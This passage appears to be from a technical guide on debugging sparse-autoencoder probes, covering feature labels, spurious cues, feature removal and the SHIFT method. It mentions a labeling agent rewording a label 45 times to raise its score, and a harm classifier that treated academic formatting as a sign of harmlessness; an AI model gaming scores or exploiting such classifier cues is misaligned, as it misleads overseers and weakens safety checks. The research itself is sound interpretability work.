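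The asthma variable was labeled correctly, and its correlation with lower mortality was real. Doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. But a hospital that followed the model might have sent asthmatic patients home, and their risk is much higher without hospital care.

The most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided against using them on patients. They knew ways to remove the asthma effect from a neural network, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns it had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single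 visible weight, which they could set to zero or change from negative to positive.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible but still readable model on the project's data from 14,199 patients. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause, since these patients may also get earlier and more aggressive care, but they would remove or edit those terms only if further investigation confirmed it.

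The model also has a variable with a misleading name. "BUN level" is the result of a blood test, but most patients have a value of zero, which means that nobody did the test or that staff assumed the result was normal. The model gives these patients a lower risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who seem healthy. For these patients, the variable reflects a doctor's impression of their health.

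Ordinary testing wouldn't have exposed the asthma problem, because the link would also hold for patients held back from training and for patients at any other hospital that treats asthmatics the same way. It breaks only when a hospital uses the predictions to decide who gets care. Caruana (2022) therefore says in the slides for a talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, that whether the model is correct depends on its use. A health insurer can use the model as it is to predict what happens under existing care, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs a repaired version.

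### Formatting cues in AI-written peer reviews

Once the reason for the asthma pattern was clear, nobody had grounds to defend it for treatment decisions. Other cues are harder to judge, even with an accurate label. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained probes to distinguish human peer reviews of scientific papers from AI-written ones. They first trained Gemma 2 2B itself to detect AI text and adapted sparse autoencoders to the resulting model. They then built the probes from features whose labels had passed an automatic check. Their dataset has 106,413 human reviews from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, along with AI-written counterparts. These are some of the most influential features, with the number of reviews in which each was active:

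| Label, in short | Evidence for | Human reviews | AI-written reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| double colons after bold section headers | GPT-4o | 11 | 54,293 |
| academic review feedback or decisions | GPT-4o | 229 | 96,612 |
| the word "potential" | GPT-4o | 15,012 | 92,929 |
| the word "thorough" | Llama | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| opening square bracket in a list | Llama | 7 | 22,541 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | a human | 78,205 | 10,209 |
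| "seem" or "seems" expressing an opinion | a human | 59,993 | 1,133 |

In this dataset, a review that activates the double-colon feature is almost certainly AI-written. Many reviews came in separate sections, and Dugan and colleagues put a bold header on each section in both classes to make such formatting less useful to the probe, so the headers alone don't identify AI reviews. The double colons could be a habit of GPT-4o, or they could come from how someone prompted it and processed its output. In the latter case, a review that a scientist got from GPT-4o in some other way would lack them. The 11 human reviews would also be worth reading, because the dataset runs to 2024 and some reviewers may have used a language model, which would put their reviews in the wrong class.

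The second label in the table can't be quite right. Every text in the dataset is a peer review, so a feature for review feedback in general should be active in far more than 229 human reviews. Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels tend to be too broad, covering much that doesn't activate the feature as well as what does.

There are good reasons to remove formatting cues. Every probe that Dugan and colleagues trained on the reviews scored almost perfectly, even one that used only features such as punctuation, parts of speech and function words. They took this as a sign that the dataset contained accidental cues. Formatting is also easy to change, since a person can type double colons and anyone can tell a language model to leave them out. Dugan and colleagues warn that cues this specific may fail on other subjects and other models. Their probes trained on Llama's reviews generally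 did worse on reviews by Qwen, Claude and Gemini than their probes trained on GPT-4o's reviews.

Dugan and colleagues say that Kantamneni and colleagues recommend removing all formatting features. The February 2025 version of the Kantamneni paper contains no such recommendation, but it does treat a punctuation feature as spurious because the feature is unrelated to the content of the texts. That reason is good when a probe has to recognize a topic, but weaker when it has to tell who wrote a text, because a person and a language model can write the same content in different ways. The feature for starting a sentence with "I" is also unrelated to content, yet removing all formatting features would leave it in place.

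Dugan and colleagues would rather have the detector's provider inspect each feature and decide case by case whether to use it. They see a good argument for using a formatting quirk if it appears consistently in AI-written text across contexts. Inspecting each feature is practical for a small probe. With their strictest label filter, an average review activates only about 34 features with non-zero weights in the GPT-4o detector.

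But inspecting a list of features isn't enough to tell which cues will fail. Dugan and colleagues also trained probes on general text from many sources. When a probe used features from the original Gemma model, the top of its list was full of HTML attributes and software licenses, which look like accidents of the dataset. Yet that probe reached an AUC of 0.88 on a test set from outside the training data, while a probe using features from the model they had trained to detect AI text reached only 0.82. The test texts share subjects with the training texts, so some shortcuts may have worked on both.

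The most useful evidence about the double colons would be reviews that other people obtained from GPT-4o with different prompts. If double colons are still common in those reviews, GPT-4o tends to produce them, and a detector can reasonably use them. If they disappear, the feature reflects how one dataset's reviews were produced, even if its label is accurate.

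## Checking whether the label is right

A wrong label makes it hard to recognize when a probe is using a shortcut, so it makes sense to check the label first. Language models often both write the labels and score them. A high score rules out some mistakes, but several kinds of wrong label can still get a high score.

### How language models write and score labels

In a 2024 blog post, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, described a version of the labeling procedure that is now widely used. The language model reads passages with brackets around the words that activate the feature most. For one feature, the bracketed words include "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", so a good label would be something like "idioms". EleutherAI estimated that labeling 1.5 million features this way would cost about $1,300 with an open model. No person could read that many labels, so the group also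 tested automatic ways of scoring them.

These scores treat the label as a classifier that predicts which texts activate the feature, so one can measure its precision and recall like a probe's. In simulation, a second language model gets the label and a new text and predicts the feature's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Detection is easier, because the model only has to pick out the passages that activate the feature. EleutherAI used 50 activating passages per feature, spread evenly from weak activations to strong ones, and 20 random passages that did not activate it. In fuzzing, the model sees activating passages with some words marked and judges whether the feature is active on those words.

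All three are better at catching labels that are too narrow than labels that are too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but detection can reveal this only if the random passages include "stop" in some other context. If one passage in 500 does, there is a 96% chance that none of the 20 random passages will. The label can then get a perfect score even if the feature is active in only one passage in 10,000, or about 5% of those containing "stop".

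Fuzzing ought to do better because it tests individual words. But the wrong markings in EleutherAI's test were on randomly chosen words, and the scoring model still failed to identify them as wrong. Good fuzzing results on the correctly marked passages are therefore weak evidence of precision.

In the reverse test, called generation, a language model writes new texts from the label and the researcher checks whether they activate the feature. EleutherAI tried this with 300 labels and found that a significant fraction failed to produce activating sentences. The test exposes many labels that are too broad, but it can miss one that is too narrow. For example, the label "'stop' after 'don't'" would produce activating sentences every time, even though it leaves out "won't stop".

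Harder negative examples are another remedy. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) chose negative sentences that closely resemble the activating ones. For the "stop" feature, "please stop here" would be such a near miss. Ma and colleagues report that near misses refute labels more effectively and reveal biases in existing labeling methods, which tend to produce labels that are too broad and omit second meanings. They got better labels by giving each one several components and revising it repeatedly.

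### An audit of 50 labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 labels by hand. They took the first 50 features of a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder with about 16,000 features, the same size as the one behind the fortune-cookie probe but four layers later. Delphi, EleutherAI's labeling software, produced the labels. Parkhamchuk and Payne required each label to cover most of the feature's activations, survive edge cases, have clear limits, mention any clear effect on the model's output, and be short enough to read. Nineteen labels failed:

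| Fault | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Describes the input when the feature is really about the model's next word | 7 |
| Correct but unclear or far too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

With 50 labels, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 26% to 52%. Only two labels were as badly wrong as the "names of researchers" label on the Italian feature. One of them described a feature that responds to words about television as responding to the preposition "on".

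Wrong labels should be much more common among a probe's surprising entries than among its entries overall, because a wrong label is more likely to look surprising. Suppose 4% of labels are factually wrong, and that a wrong label looks surprising in a probe's list 80% of the time and a correct one 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 entries, 40 would have wrong labels, and 32 of those would look surprising, as would 48 of the 960 with correct labels. So 32 of the 80 surprising entries, or 40%, would have wrong labels, which is ten times the overall rate.

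Labels also fail when a feature is easier to describe by its effect on the model's next word. EleutherAI found one that is active on function words and punctuation marks with nothing obvious in common, but it makes "her", "she" and similar words more likely to come next. Comparing a feature's decoder direction with the directions the model uses to choose each output word can reveal such effects. These effects matter for a last-token probe because activations at the end of a text may reflect what the model predicts will come next. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced intervention scoring, which evaluates whether the effects of changing a feature make sense, and found that it explains some features that other scores miss.

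Parkhamchuk and Payne also asked interpretability researchers to write careful labels for 27 features, using their own test prompts. These labels scored 58.0% on detection, compared with 85.1% for Delphi's automatic labels. For one feature, Delphi's label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%, while the human label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Averaged over three scores, Delphi's labels got 83.8% and the human labels 67.6%. Parkhamchuk and Payne exaggerate this gap in their summary by comparing Delphi's average with the humans' detection score.

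Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scoring model misapplied the human labels because of the qualifications in them. They also see weak evidence that many features have no accurate one-sentence description. But their scorer was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and EleutherAI had found that scores depend on the size of the scoring model, so a stronger one might have applied the labels better. In any case, someone choosing between the two "so far" labels by score would have picked the less complete one.

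### Weak activations, second meanings and different texts

A label writer who sees only the strongest activations tends to write too narrow a label. EleutherAI found that labels written from the top passages did worse than labels written from passages sampled across the whole range. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that lower activations, which make up over 98% of the total, are much noisier than the strongest ones. A probe's training set may contain only these weaker activations, because 128 sentences are unlikely to include any of the most extreme examples from a corpus of millions of words. The label may then describe texts that had no influence on the weight.

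Some features have more than one meaning, which researchers call polysemanticity. For example, a feature might be active on passages about clouds in the sky and on passages about cloud computing, with 95% of them about the weather. If the label writer sees 20 of these passages at random, there is a 36% chance that none is about computing, and the label will probably be "clouds and weather". In a probe for texts about AI, the feature might get a large positive weight from sentences about servers. The label would then fairly describe how the feature behaves in the general corpus but be wrong for every sentence that produced the weight.

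A good label score doesn't rule this out. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) derived conditions that any reliable measure of polysemanticity has to meet, then tested several measures on autoencoders for Gemma and GPT-2. Scores from language-model labeling took the most compute but did worse than far simpler measures.

Even a corpus that resembles the probe's texts can produce a wrong label. Dugan and colleagues imagine a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the corpus, the label will probably mention only "Tom". That label will get a perfect score, because the scoring passages come from the same corpus. The error would show up only in new text where "Tom" appears without "Hello" before it.

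Labels for abstract behavior have the same problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* concluded that features that seem to respond to reasoning may instead track simpler cues that accompany it. If a feature responds to "therefore", the label "logical reasoning" will fit most of its examples, but the feature won't activate on an argument written without that word.

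### When a feature misses cases that its label covers

Labels come from texts on which the feature is active, so they provide no information about similar texts on which it is inactive. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features fail to activate on similar texts. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 activating passages and had it write 10 new ones of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. They left the label out because a bad label would produce bad test passages and make a good feature look unreliable. When they included labels in early trials, fewer of the new passages activated the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

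Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder that has about a million. Of these, 2,061 were active often enough to test and stayed active when the passages were shortened. Most had high sensitivity. Among the 1,347 with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. These figures don't support Parkhamchuk and Payne, who cite the study as showing that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity. The true share could be higher than 6%, since Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that need a long context.

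They also checked that the failures weren't due to badly written passages. Raters who didn't know each passage's source compared 62 new passages that had failed to activate a feature with original passages that had activated it. They judged 79% of the new passages and 83% of real activating passages indistinguishable from the originals.

Larger autoencoders had lower sensitivity. The average was 0.92 to 0.94 for Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. If the pattern extends to smaller autoencoders, missed cases should be even rarer in the fortune-cookie probe's autoencoder.

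One cause of missed cases is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's job. Suppose a language model represents mathematics along the direction (1, 0) and adds the direction (0, 1) for algebra. A text about algebra has the activation (3, 4). With a separate feature for each direction, the autoencoder needs both of them:

3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 4)

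If the algebra feature's decoder direction is (0.6, 0.8), one feature is enough:

5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)

Training favors an algebra feature that already includes mathematics, because the reconstruction is equally good and the penalty for active features is smaller. The mathematics feature then stays active on geometry and calculus but not on algebra. In practice the mathematics and algebra parts won't always occur in the same proportion, so the absorption may be incomplete.

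Absorption can give a feature an absurd weight even when the probe is sound. In a probe trained to recognize algebra, the mathematics feature will be active only on negative examples, such as texts about geometry. It will therefore get a negative weight, and mathematics will seem to be evidence against algebra. Reading more of the texts that activate the feature won't reveal the problem, because the label "mathematics" fits all of them. One has to check algebra texts, where the feature is inactive.

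In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, the living-room feature's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.64 on French translations because it missed mentions in French. To find out why their probe did badly on those texts, they had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight of the probe's features by how relevant their labels were, and told it to mark down any that the translation would make unreliable. o1 ranked the living-room feature first. It could not have told from the label "mentions of living rooms" that the French phrase wouldn't activate the feature.

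The feature was still active on some French texts, however. By the formula for the highest possible AUC, a score of 0.64 requires it to be active on at least 28% of the texts in one class, so it must have responded to something other than the French phrase. Tian and colleagues' test would probably have missed the problem, because a language model given only English passages usually writes more English ones, and checking whether a feature works in French requires testing it on French text.

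### Filtering by score and newer explainers

If poor labels make a probe hard to debug, one option is to leave out the features that have them. Dugan and colleagues did this for their detectors of AI-written text. A language model used each label to predict how strongly 50 documents would activate the feature, and the label's score was the rank correlation with the true activations. They kept only features scoring above 0.7. These are the AUCs before and after the filter, on held-out texts like the training data and on two test sets from outside it:

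| Features from | Like the training data | COLING test set | RAID test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope autoencoders | 0.971 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.882 | 0.952 → 0.930 |
| Autoencoders adapted to the task's texts | 0.978 → 0.969 | 0.959 → 0.953 | 0.953 → 0.945 |
| Model and autoencoders both adapted | 0.995 → 0.992 | 0.831 → 0.824 | 0.917 → 0.920 |

Dugan and colleagues conclude that the filter doesn't substantially reduce performance on outside texts, which is true of the adapted autoencoders but not of the original ones, the kind Zuiderveld used. With the original ones, the COLING score fell by 0.06. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human texts, that detector caught 81.8% of the AI-written texts before the filter and 61.3% after it.

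Labels that pass the filter can still be too broad. In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues had language models turn some labels into regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. They compared each pattern's matches with the feature's activations using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when both are perfect. About half the labels scored 0.995 or more. The others left out restrictions to varying degrees, so their patterns matched text that didn't activate the feature. Dugan and colleagues don't say how many labels they checked. Regular expressions also suit labels about particular words or punctuation better than labels about topics, which are probably harder to define exactly.

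Another option is to get better labels. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained language models to write a label directly from a feature's decoder direction. The model first learned from existing Neuronpedia labels, then proposed several new labels for each feature. A second model wrote texts from each proposal, and the training rewarded proposals whose texts activated the feature strongly. Their main test measured how often texts written from a label activate its feature. They ran it on two layers in each of three language models, and the averages over those six layers are:

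| Label writer | Texts that activate the feature |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default, GPT-4o-mini | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% |
| SAEExplainer | 49% |

Most of the improvement over the default comes from using a stronger language model, which is much easier than training a new one. Asking a current model for a new label is therefore worthwhile for a single surprising feature. The test also favors SAEExplainer, because its training rewarded nearly the same thing the test measures. The reward depended on the text that activated the feature most strongly, so a label that named only one reliable trigger could still score well.

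A feature's default label can be far off. In one of He and colleagues' examples, Neuronpedia labeled a feature "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", but a text written from that label didn't activate it. A text written from SAEExplainer's label, which named the programming language Dart, produced an activation of 135.54, above Neuronpedia's recorded maximum of 80.6. In another example, GPT-5's label was about verbs ending in "-s", and SAEExplainer's was about film titles containing "Hates". The text written from SAEExplainer's label activated the feature, but it included both film titles and the word "Hates", so the result doesn't show whether the word alone would have activated it.

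### Testing a rival label for the fortune-cookie feature

Testing labels against each other avoids some of these problems. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that writes several explanations for each feature, designs experiments to test them and revises them based on the results. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent could also test sentences that should activate the feature, sentences that shouldn't, pairs that differ in one element, and edge cases meant to refute the current label. But it also had access to the label scores, and in one run it tried 45 rewordings of a label to gain two percentage points. A person checking one feature can ignore the scores and look directly at the activations.

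A first step in testing the fortune-cookie label on feature 11485 would be to print the feature's last-token activation on all 128 of the probe's sentences, along with their classes. Nobody has reported doing this. Zuiderveld's negative sentences are about people and traditional or mechanical processes, so few of them are likely to mention fortune cookies. Yet the feature must be active on the last token of at least one training sentence, because otherwise the L1 penalty would have set its weight to zero. If it is active on only two or three sentences, the weight may be due to chance. If it is active on twenty, those sentences are the best evidence of what the label should be.

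The next step is to write a rival label from those sentences, preferably with the help of someone who hasn't seen the published one. One plausible rival is "short maxims about people". "Authors write novels by hand" is a brief general statement, a little like the messages inside fortune cookies. Passages about fortune cookies often quote such messages, so a label writer could have mistaken a feature for maxims for one about fortune cookies. The rival has to mention people because Zuiderveld's AI sentences are equally brief and general, so a feature for all maxims would have no obvious reason to get a negative weight.

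Both labels then need testing on new sentences, perhaps 20 of each kind:

| Kind of sentence | Example | Published label predicts | Rival predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune cookies | "The waiter brought fortune cookies with the bill" | Active | Inactive |
| Other superstitions | "My aunt refuses to walk under ladders" | Active | Inactive |
| Short maxims | "Patient people finish what they start" | Inactive | Active |
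| Near misses | "The waiter brought oat biscuits with the bill" | Inactive | Inactive |

The published label mentions only superstitions associated with fortune cookies, so its prediction for ladders is debatable. Whoever runs the test should decide this before looking at any activations, and should record both the last-token activation, which the probe uses, and the highest activation anywhere in the sentence. In the waiter example, the feature could be active on "cookies" but inactive on "bill", which would support the published label without explaining the feature's weight in the probe.

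If the feature is active on the cookies and ladders but not the maxims, the published label is right, and we still need to explain why the feature was active on Zuiderveld's sentences. If it is active only on the maxims, the rival label is better. If it is active on all three kinds but not the near misses, it may need a broader label or have two meanings. If it is also active on the oat biscuits, it may respond to restaurants or to something more general. A feature that is inactive on all 20 sentences of one kind is probably active on less than 14% of such sentences, so 20 sentences are enough to reveal a strong pattern but may miss rare exceptions.

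A method from EleutherAI can show whether a single word is enough to activate a feature. They put an activating token among 19 random ones and checked whether the feature was still active. If "fortune" activates feature 11485 in this test, the feature can activate without any mention of cookies or superstition, and "She inherited a fortune" will probably activate it too.

How strongly the feature activates also matters. Suppose its activation reaches 40 on fortune cookies and 3 on maxims. The published label would be right about the strongest activations. But if the activation never exceeded 3 on the training sentences, the weight would have been learned from the maxims, and the rival label would be better for interpreting this probe. The feature would contribute −0.0155 × 3, or about −0.05, on a maxim and −0.0155 × 40, or −0.62, on a text about fortune cookies. The probe would then subtract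 over ten times as much for a subject that may never have appeared in its training data.

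## Removing a feature from the probe

If a feature looks wrong, *Making Linear Probes Interpretable* recommends deleting it from the file that stores the weights, which takes seconds. But "removal" can mean at least three operations, and the choice can change whether comparing the probe's results before and after suggests that the feature was a shortcut.

### Three ways to remove a feature

The quickest way to remove a feature is to set its weight to zero and leave everything else unchanged. This measures how much the existing probe relies on the feature. Each text's score changes by exactly the feature's contribution, so texts on which the feature is inactive keep their scores. If the fortune-cookie feature has an activation of 10 on a sentence, it contributes −0.155, so removing it raises the score by 0.155. With a cutoff of 0.5, the sentence will now count as being about AI if it originally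 scored 0.40, but not if it scored 0.20.

With only about 26 validation sentences, there may be none close enough to the cutoff for removing the feature to change the probe's answer. An unchanged accuracy of 88.5% would then be very weak evidence that the feature doesn't matter. On a larger test set, it helps to look only at the texts whose answer changes. If ten change and nine of them go from right to wrong, the feature was probably helping, since chance alone gives a split that uneven only about once in 50 tries.

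Zeroing a negative weight also raises the average score. If the feature's average activation is 4, the rise is 0.062, and the probe classifies more texts as being about AI. Its accuracy may fall just because the cutoff is now in the wrong place. Adding the feature's average contribution to the constant corrects the shift, and comparing AUCs avoids the problem.

Another way is to delete the feature and refit the probe on the rest, which tests whether the other features can replace it. Suppose two features have identical activations, with weights of 0.03 and 0.01. Zeroing the first weight removes three quarters of their combined contribution, so the first feature looks important. After a refit without it, the second feature's weight rises to 0.04 and the probe gives the same answers as before, so the first feature looks unnecessary. Both results are correct, because the original probe relied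 on the feature but the task doesn't require it.

A refit can also bring in a feature that wasn't on the original list, because an L1 penalty often keeps only one of several near-copies. If someone deleted the fortune-cookie feature and another feature replaced it with a weight of about −0.015, the new feature's label would be a second clue to what the training sentences had in common. But if the original feature was a shortcut, its replacement is probably the same shortcut. Removing the shortcut would require deleting the whole group of near-copies.

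The third way is to subtract the feature from the language model's activation before the probe reads it:

new activation = x − fⱼdⱼ

In the earlier toy model, the activation was (3.1, 5.1, 1.6), and feature A had a strength of 5 and a direction of (0.6, 0.8, 0). Subtracting A leaves (0.1, 1.1, 1.6), which is feature B's part plus the small remainder that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) keeps the remainder when removing features. Its autoencoders leave 1–15% of the activation's variance unexplained, and dropping the remainder would change the results for reasons unrelated to the feature.

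A probe on raw activations has no separate weight for each feature, but it can still be tested by subtracting a feature from the activation. If the probe has weights p, removing the feature changes the score by −fⱼ(dⱼ · p). With p = (1, −1, 0), the toy activation scores −2.0 before A is removed and −1.0 after. The product dⱼ · p acts as the feature's weight in the raw probe. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) rank features by their effect on a raw probe, multiplying this product by the difference between the feature's average values in the two classes. The result is the same quantity as a feature's part of the class gap in a probe on features.

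For a probe on features from the same layer, zeroing a feature's activation is the same as zeroing its weight. The results can differ if the researcher runs the encoder again on the edited activation, because decoder directions overlap and other features may change. They can also differ if the researcher removes the feature in an earlier layer, because the edit changes what the later layers compute.

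Removing a feature can lower the probe's performance even if the feature provided no evidence about the target class. In the earlier example of suppression, x₂ responds only to formal style, but zeroing its weight lowers the probe's AUC from 1.0 to 0.875. Refitting doesn't help, because x₁ is the only feature left and any positive weight on it ranks the texts in the same order.

### Removal and the label

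Removing a feature can't by itself show that its label is wrong, because none of these operations uses the label. For example, if a probe uses only Kantamneni and colleagues' feature for places in Italy, removing that feature lowers the probe's AUC from 0.989 to 0.5, whether the label is "names of researchers and scientific authors" or "Italian things".

Removing a feature can help indirectly by pointing to texts worth reading. If zeroing the fortune-cookie feature's weight changes the probe's answers on five sentences, and none of them mentions luck or food, the label may be wrong. But the evidence comes from reading the sentences, and sorting all the sentences by the feature's contribution would find the same ones without removing anything.

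A researcher may also rely on the label when choosing test data. Suppose they collect new texts in which fortune cookies come up equally often in the AI and non-AI classes. If the label is right and complete, the feature can't help separate these classes, so removing it should make no difference or improve the results. If removing it still makes the probe worse, the feature must be helping in some other way.

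These are the results to expect from zeroing a feature's weight, if the test set is large enough:

| Cause of the surprising weight | Ordinary test data | Data balanced for what the label names | Data from actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd but sensible cue | Worse | Same or better | Worse |
| Sound cue, wrong label | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Shortcut | Worse | Same or better | Same or better |
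| Both faults | Worse | Worse | Same or better |
| Chance | Same or slightly better | Same or slightly better | Same or slightly better |
| Suppression | Worse | Worse | Worse if the unwanted variation is still there |
| Wrong target classes | Worse if the same people sorted the test texts | Same or better | Better once someone sorts the texts correctly |

The first four rows have the same result on ordinary test data, so that test can't distinguish a valid feature from a spurious one. Balanced data can reveal that a feature's label is wrong, and data from actual use can reveal that the probe relies on a shortcut. Suppression produces nearly the same pattern as a valid cue with a wrong label, but the feature's class averages should distinguish the two.

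Balancing the data makes any correctly labelled cue useless, even a sensible one. If messages about texting are equally common among spam and ordinary messages, the texting feature no longer helps to identify spam, and removing it may improve the probe on that data. The improvement would show that the probe relied on the cue, but not that the cue is a shortcut in a real inbox, so someone still has to decide whether the probe should use it.

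After a refit, other features can make up for the missing one, so any "worse" in the table can become "same". Showing that a feature is a shortcut also requires test data that break the suspected link, and a change of language or source may leave it intact. Using several test sets helps. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used a range of datasets to test features that represent whether a question is answerable, and points out that abstract features can appear differently in each context.

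### The academic-formatting feature

A loss on ordinary test data can be misleading, as it was with the classifier that Bricken and colleagues trained to recognise harmful requests about biological weapons. They looked at the examples that activated the classifier's most important features and found one for academic formatting, which the classifier treated as evidence that a request was harmless.

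They then counted how often the feature was active in each test set. In the first three synthetic sets, it was active on 10–15% of the examples, a large majority of which were harmless. If half of all requests are harmful, and the feature is active on 12% of requests, 80% of them harmless, then its AUC on its own is only about 0.57 if its activation is the same whenever it is active. But on the requests that activate it, a large weight can determine the probe's output.

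Bricken and colleagues set the feature's activations to zero and retrained the classifier. The retrained classifier did worse on all the synthetic test sets except the fourth and fifth, and about the same on the human-written requests. They concluded that several of the synthetic sets probably share the same spurious correlation.

Someone with only the first synthetic set would have seen the classifier get worse without the feature and might have kept it. The third set wouldn't have corrected the mistake, although it looks like a demanding test. It is the second set translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into encodings such as base64. Translation doesn't change what a prompt asks for, so requests for italic headers are still linked to harmlessness.

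The neutral result on human-written requests is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it has several possible explanations. People may rarely ask for academic formatting, in which case removing the feature would change little. Formatting requests may be equally common among harmful and harmless requests, or other features may have taken over after the retraining. Only the second explanation directly contradicts the link that the classifier learned. Comparing how often the feature is active in harmful and harmless human-written requests would tell the explanations apart.

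### Pruning features by their labels

Labels matter when people use them to choose which features to remove. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on three tasks where their probes on features did badly after a distribution shift: recognizing politicians, mentions of living rooms, and logical entailment. For each task, they took the top eight features from their filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the labels, and o1 ranked them by relevance. Kantamneni and colleagues then compared a probe on all eight features with probes that left out the ones o1 ranked lowest.

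Keeping only the top feature raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for living rooms and 0.052 for entailment. For politicians, the paper's main text reports an increase of 0.077, but this is probably a mistake for a decrease, because according to the next sentence the task needs all eight features, and the appendix lists it as the only task where pruning failed.

These are the eight features for the living-room task, in o1's order, each with the AUC of a probe that uses it alone:

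| Rank | Label, in short | Original data | French translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | living rooms or parlors | 1.000 | 0.640 |
| 2 | indoor locations, times of day | 0.870 | 0.618 |
| 3 | rooms and enclosed spaces | 0.690 | 0.474 |
| 4 | places within a house | 0.752 | 0.621 |
| 5 | attractions and travel | 0.670 | 0.453 |
| 6 | numbers, dates and measurements | 0.747 | 0.540 |
| 7 | technical terms about computers and engineering | 0.922 | 0.451 |
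| 8 | laboratory equipment and materials | 0.732 | 0.648 |

A strong result on ordinary data isn't enough reason to keep a feature. The seventh feature, for example, had the second-highest AUC on the original data but did no better than guessing on the French texts. o1 was right to rank it near the bottom, as its label suggested.

However, the feature that o1 ranked last, 51330, had the highest AUC on the French texts. Its lead over the living-room feature is too small to mean much, because an AUC near 0.64 on 300 texts has a standard error of about 0.03 if the classes are the same size. But its AUC of 0.648 is clearly better than guessing. The formula for the highest possible AUC implies that the feature is active on at least 30% of the French texts in one of the classes, and it is hard to see why so many would be about laboratory equipment. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the label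 may need improving or that the feature detects something spurious in the test set, but they didn't investigate.

They describe o1's ranking as roughly matching the features' performance on shifted data, but the rank correlation is only 0.17 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). Without feature 51330 it is 0.75, so the labels were a reasonable guide to the other seven features but badly wrong about that one.

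Kantamneni and colleagues conclude from the small gains that spurious correlations aren't the main reason for the losses on shifted data. This follows only if the ranking put the spurious features near the bottom. The pruning would keep a spurious feature with a relevant-sounding label and remove a useful feature with an irrelevant-sounding one. For living rooms, better evidence for their conclusion is that the top feature doesn't respond to the French phrase at all. Going from eight features to one is also a poor test of any particular feature, because it removes seven at once.

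### SHIFT

Pruning worked much better in an experiment by Marks and colleagues, where the shortcut was obvious and a person chose the features. Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), is meant for cases where the intended signal and the shortcut predict the training classes equally well, so the training data can't show which one the classifier should use.

The experiment used a linear classifier trained to distinguish professors from nurses in Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by recognizing either occupation or gender. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

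The classifier reads activations from Pythia-70M, a small open language model. SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much zeroing each feature would affect the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and keep the features with the largest effects. There were 67 of these, from several parts of the model.
2. Inspect each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues looked at texts that strongly activate the feature and at the words that it makes the model more or less likely to predict. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, many because they had to do with gender.
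3. Remove the irrelevant features from the activations.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data.

Step 1 is an estimate because running the model again for every feature would take too long. Marks and colleagues instead measure how sensitive the classifier is to small changes in each feature, at ten points between the feature's normal value and zero, and use these sensitivities to approximate the effect of removing the feature.

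Their results include how often the classifier's answers match each person's occupation and gender, where 50% on gender means no reliance on it. One can also work out how the classifier did on people who fit the pattern in the training data and on those who don't. For a male professor or a female nurse, an answer that is right about occupation is also right about gender. For a female professor or a male nurse, every answer is right about exactly one of them. The two accuracies therefore add up to 50% plus the accuracy on the people who fit the pattern. For the original classifier, 61.9% + 87.4% = 149.3%, so that accuracy is 99.3%. The last two columns come from this calculation:

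| Classifier | Occupation | Gender | Worst group | Fits the training pattern | Doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
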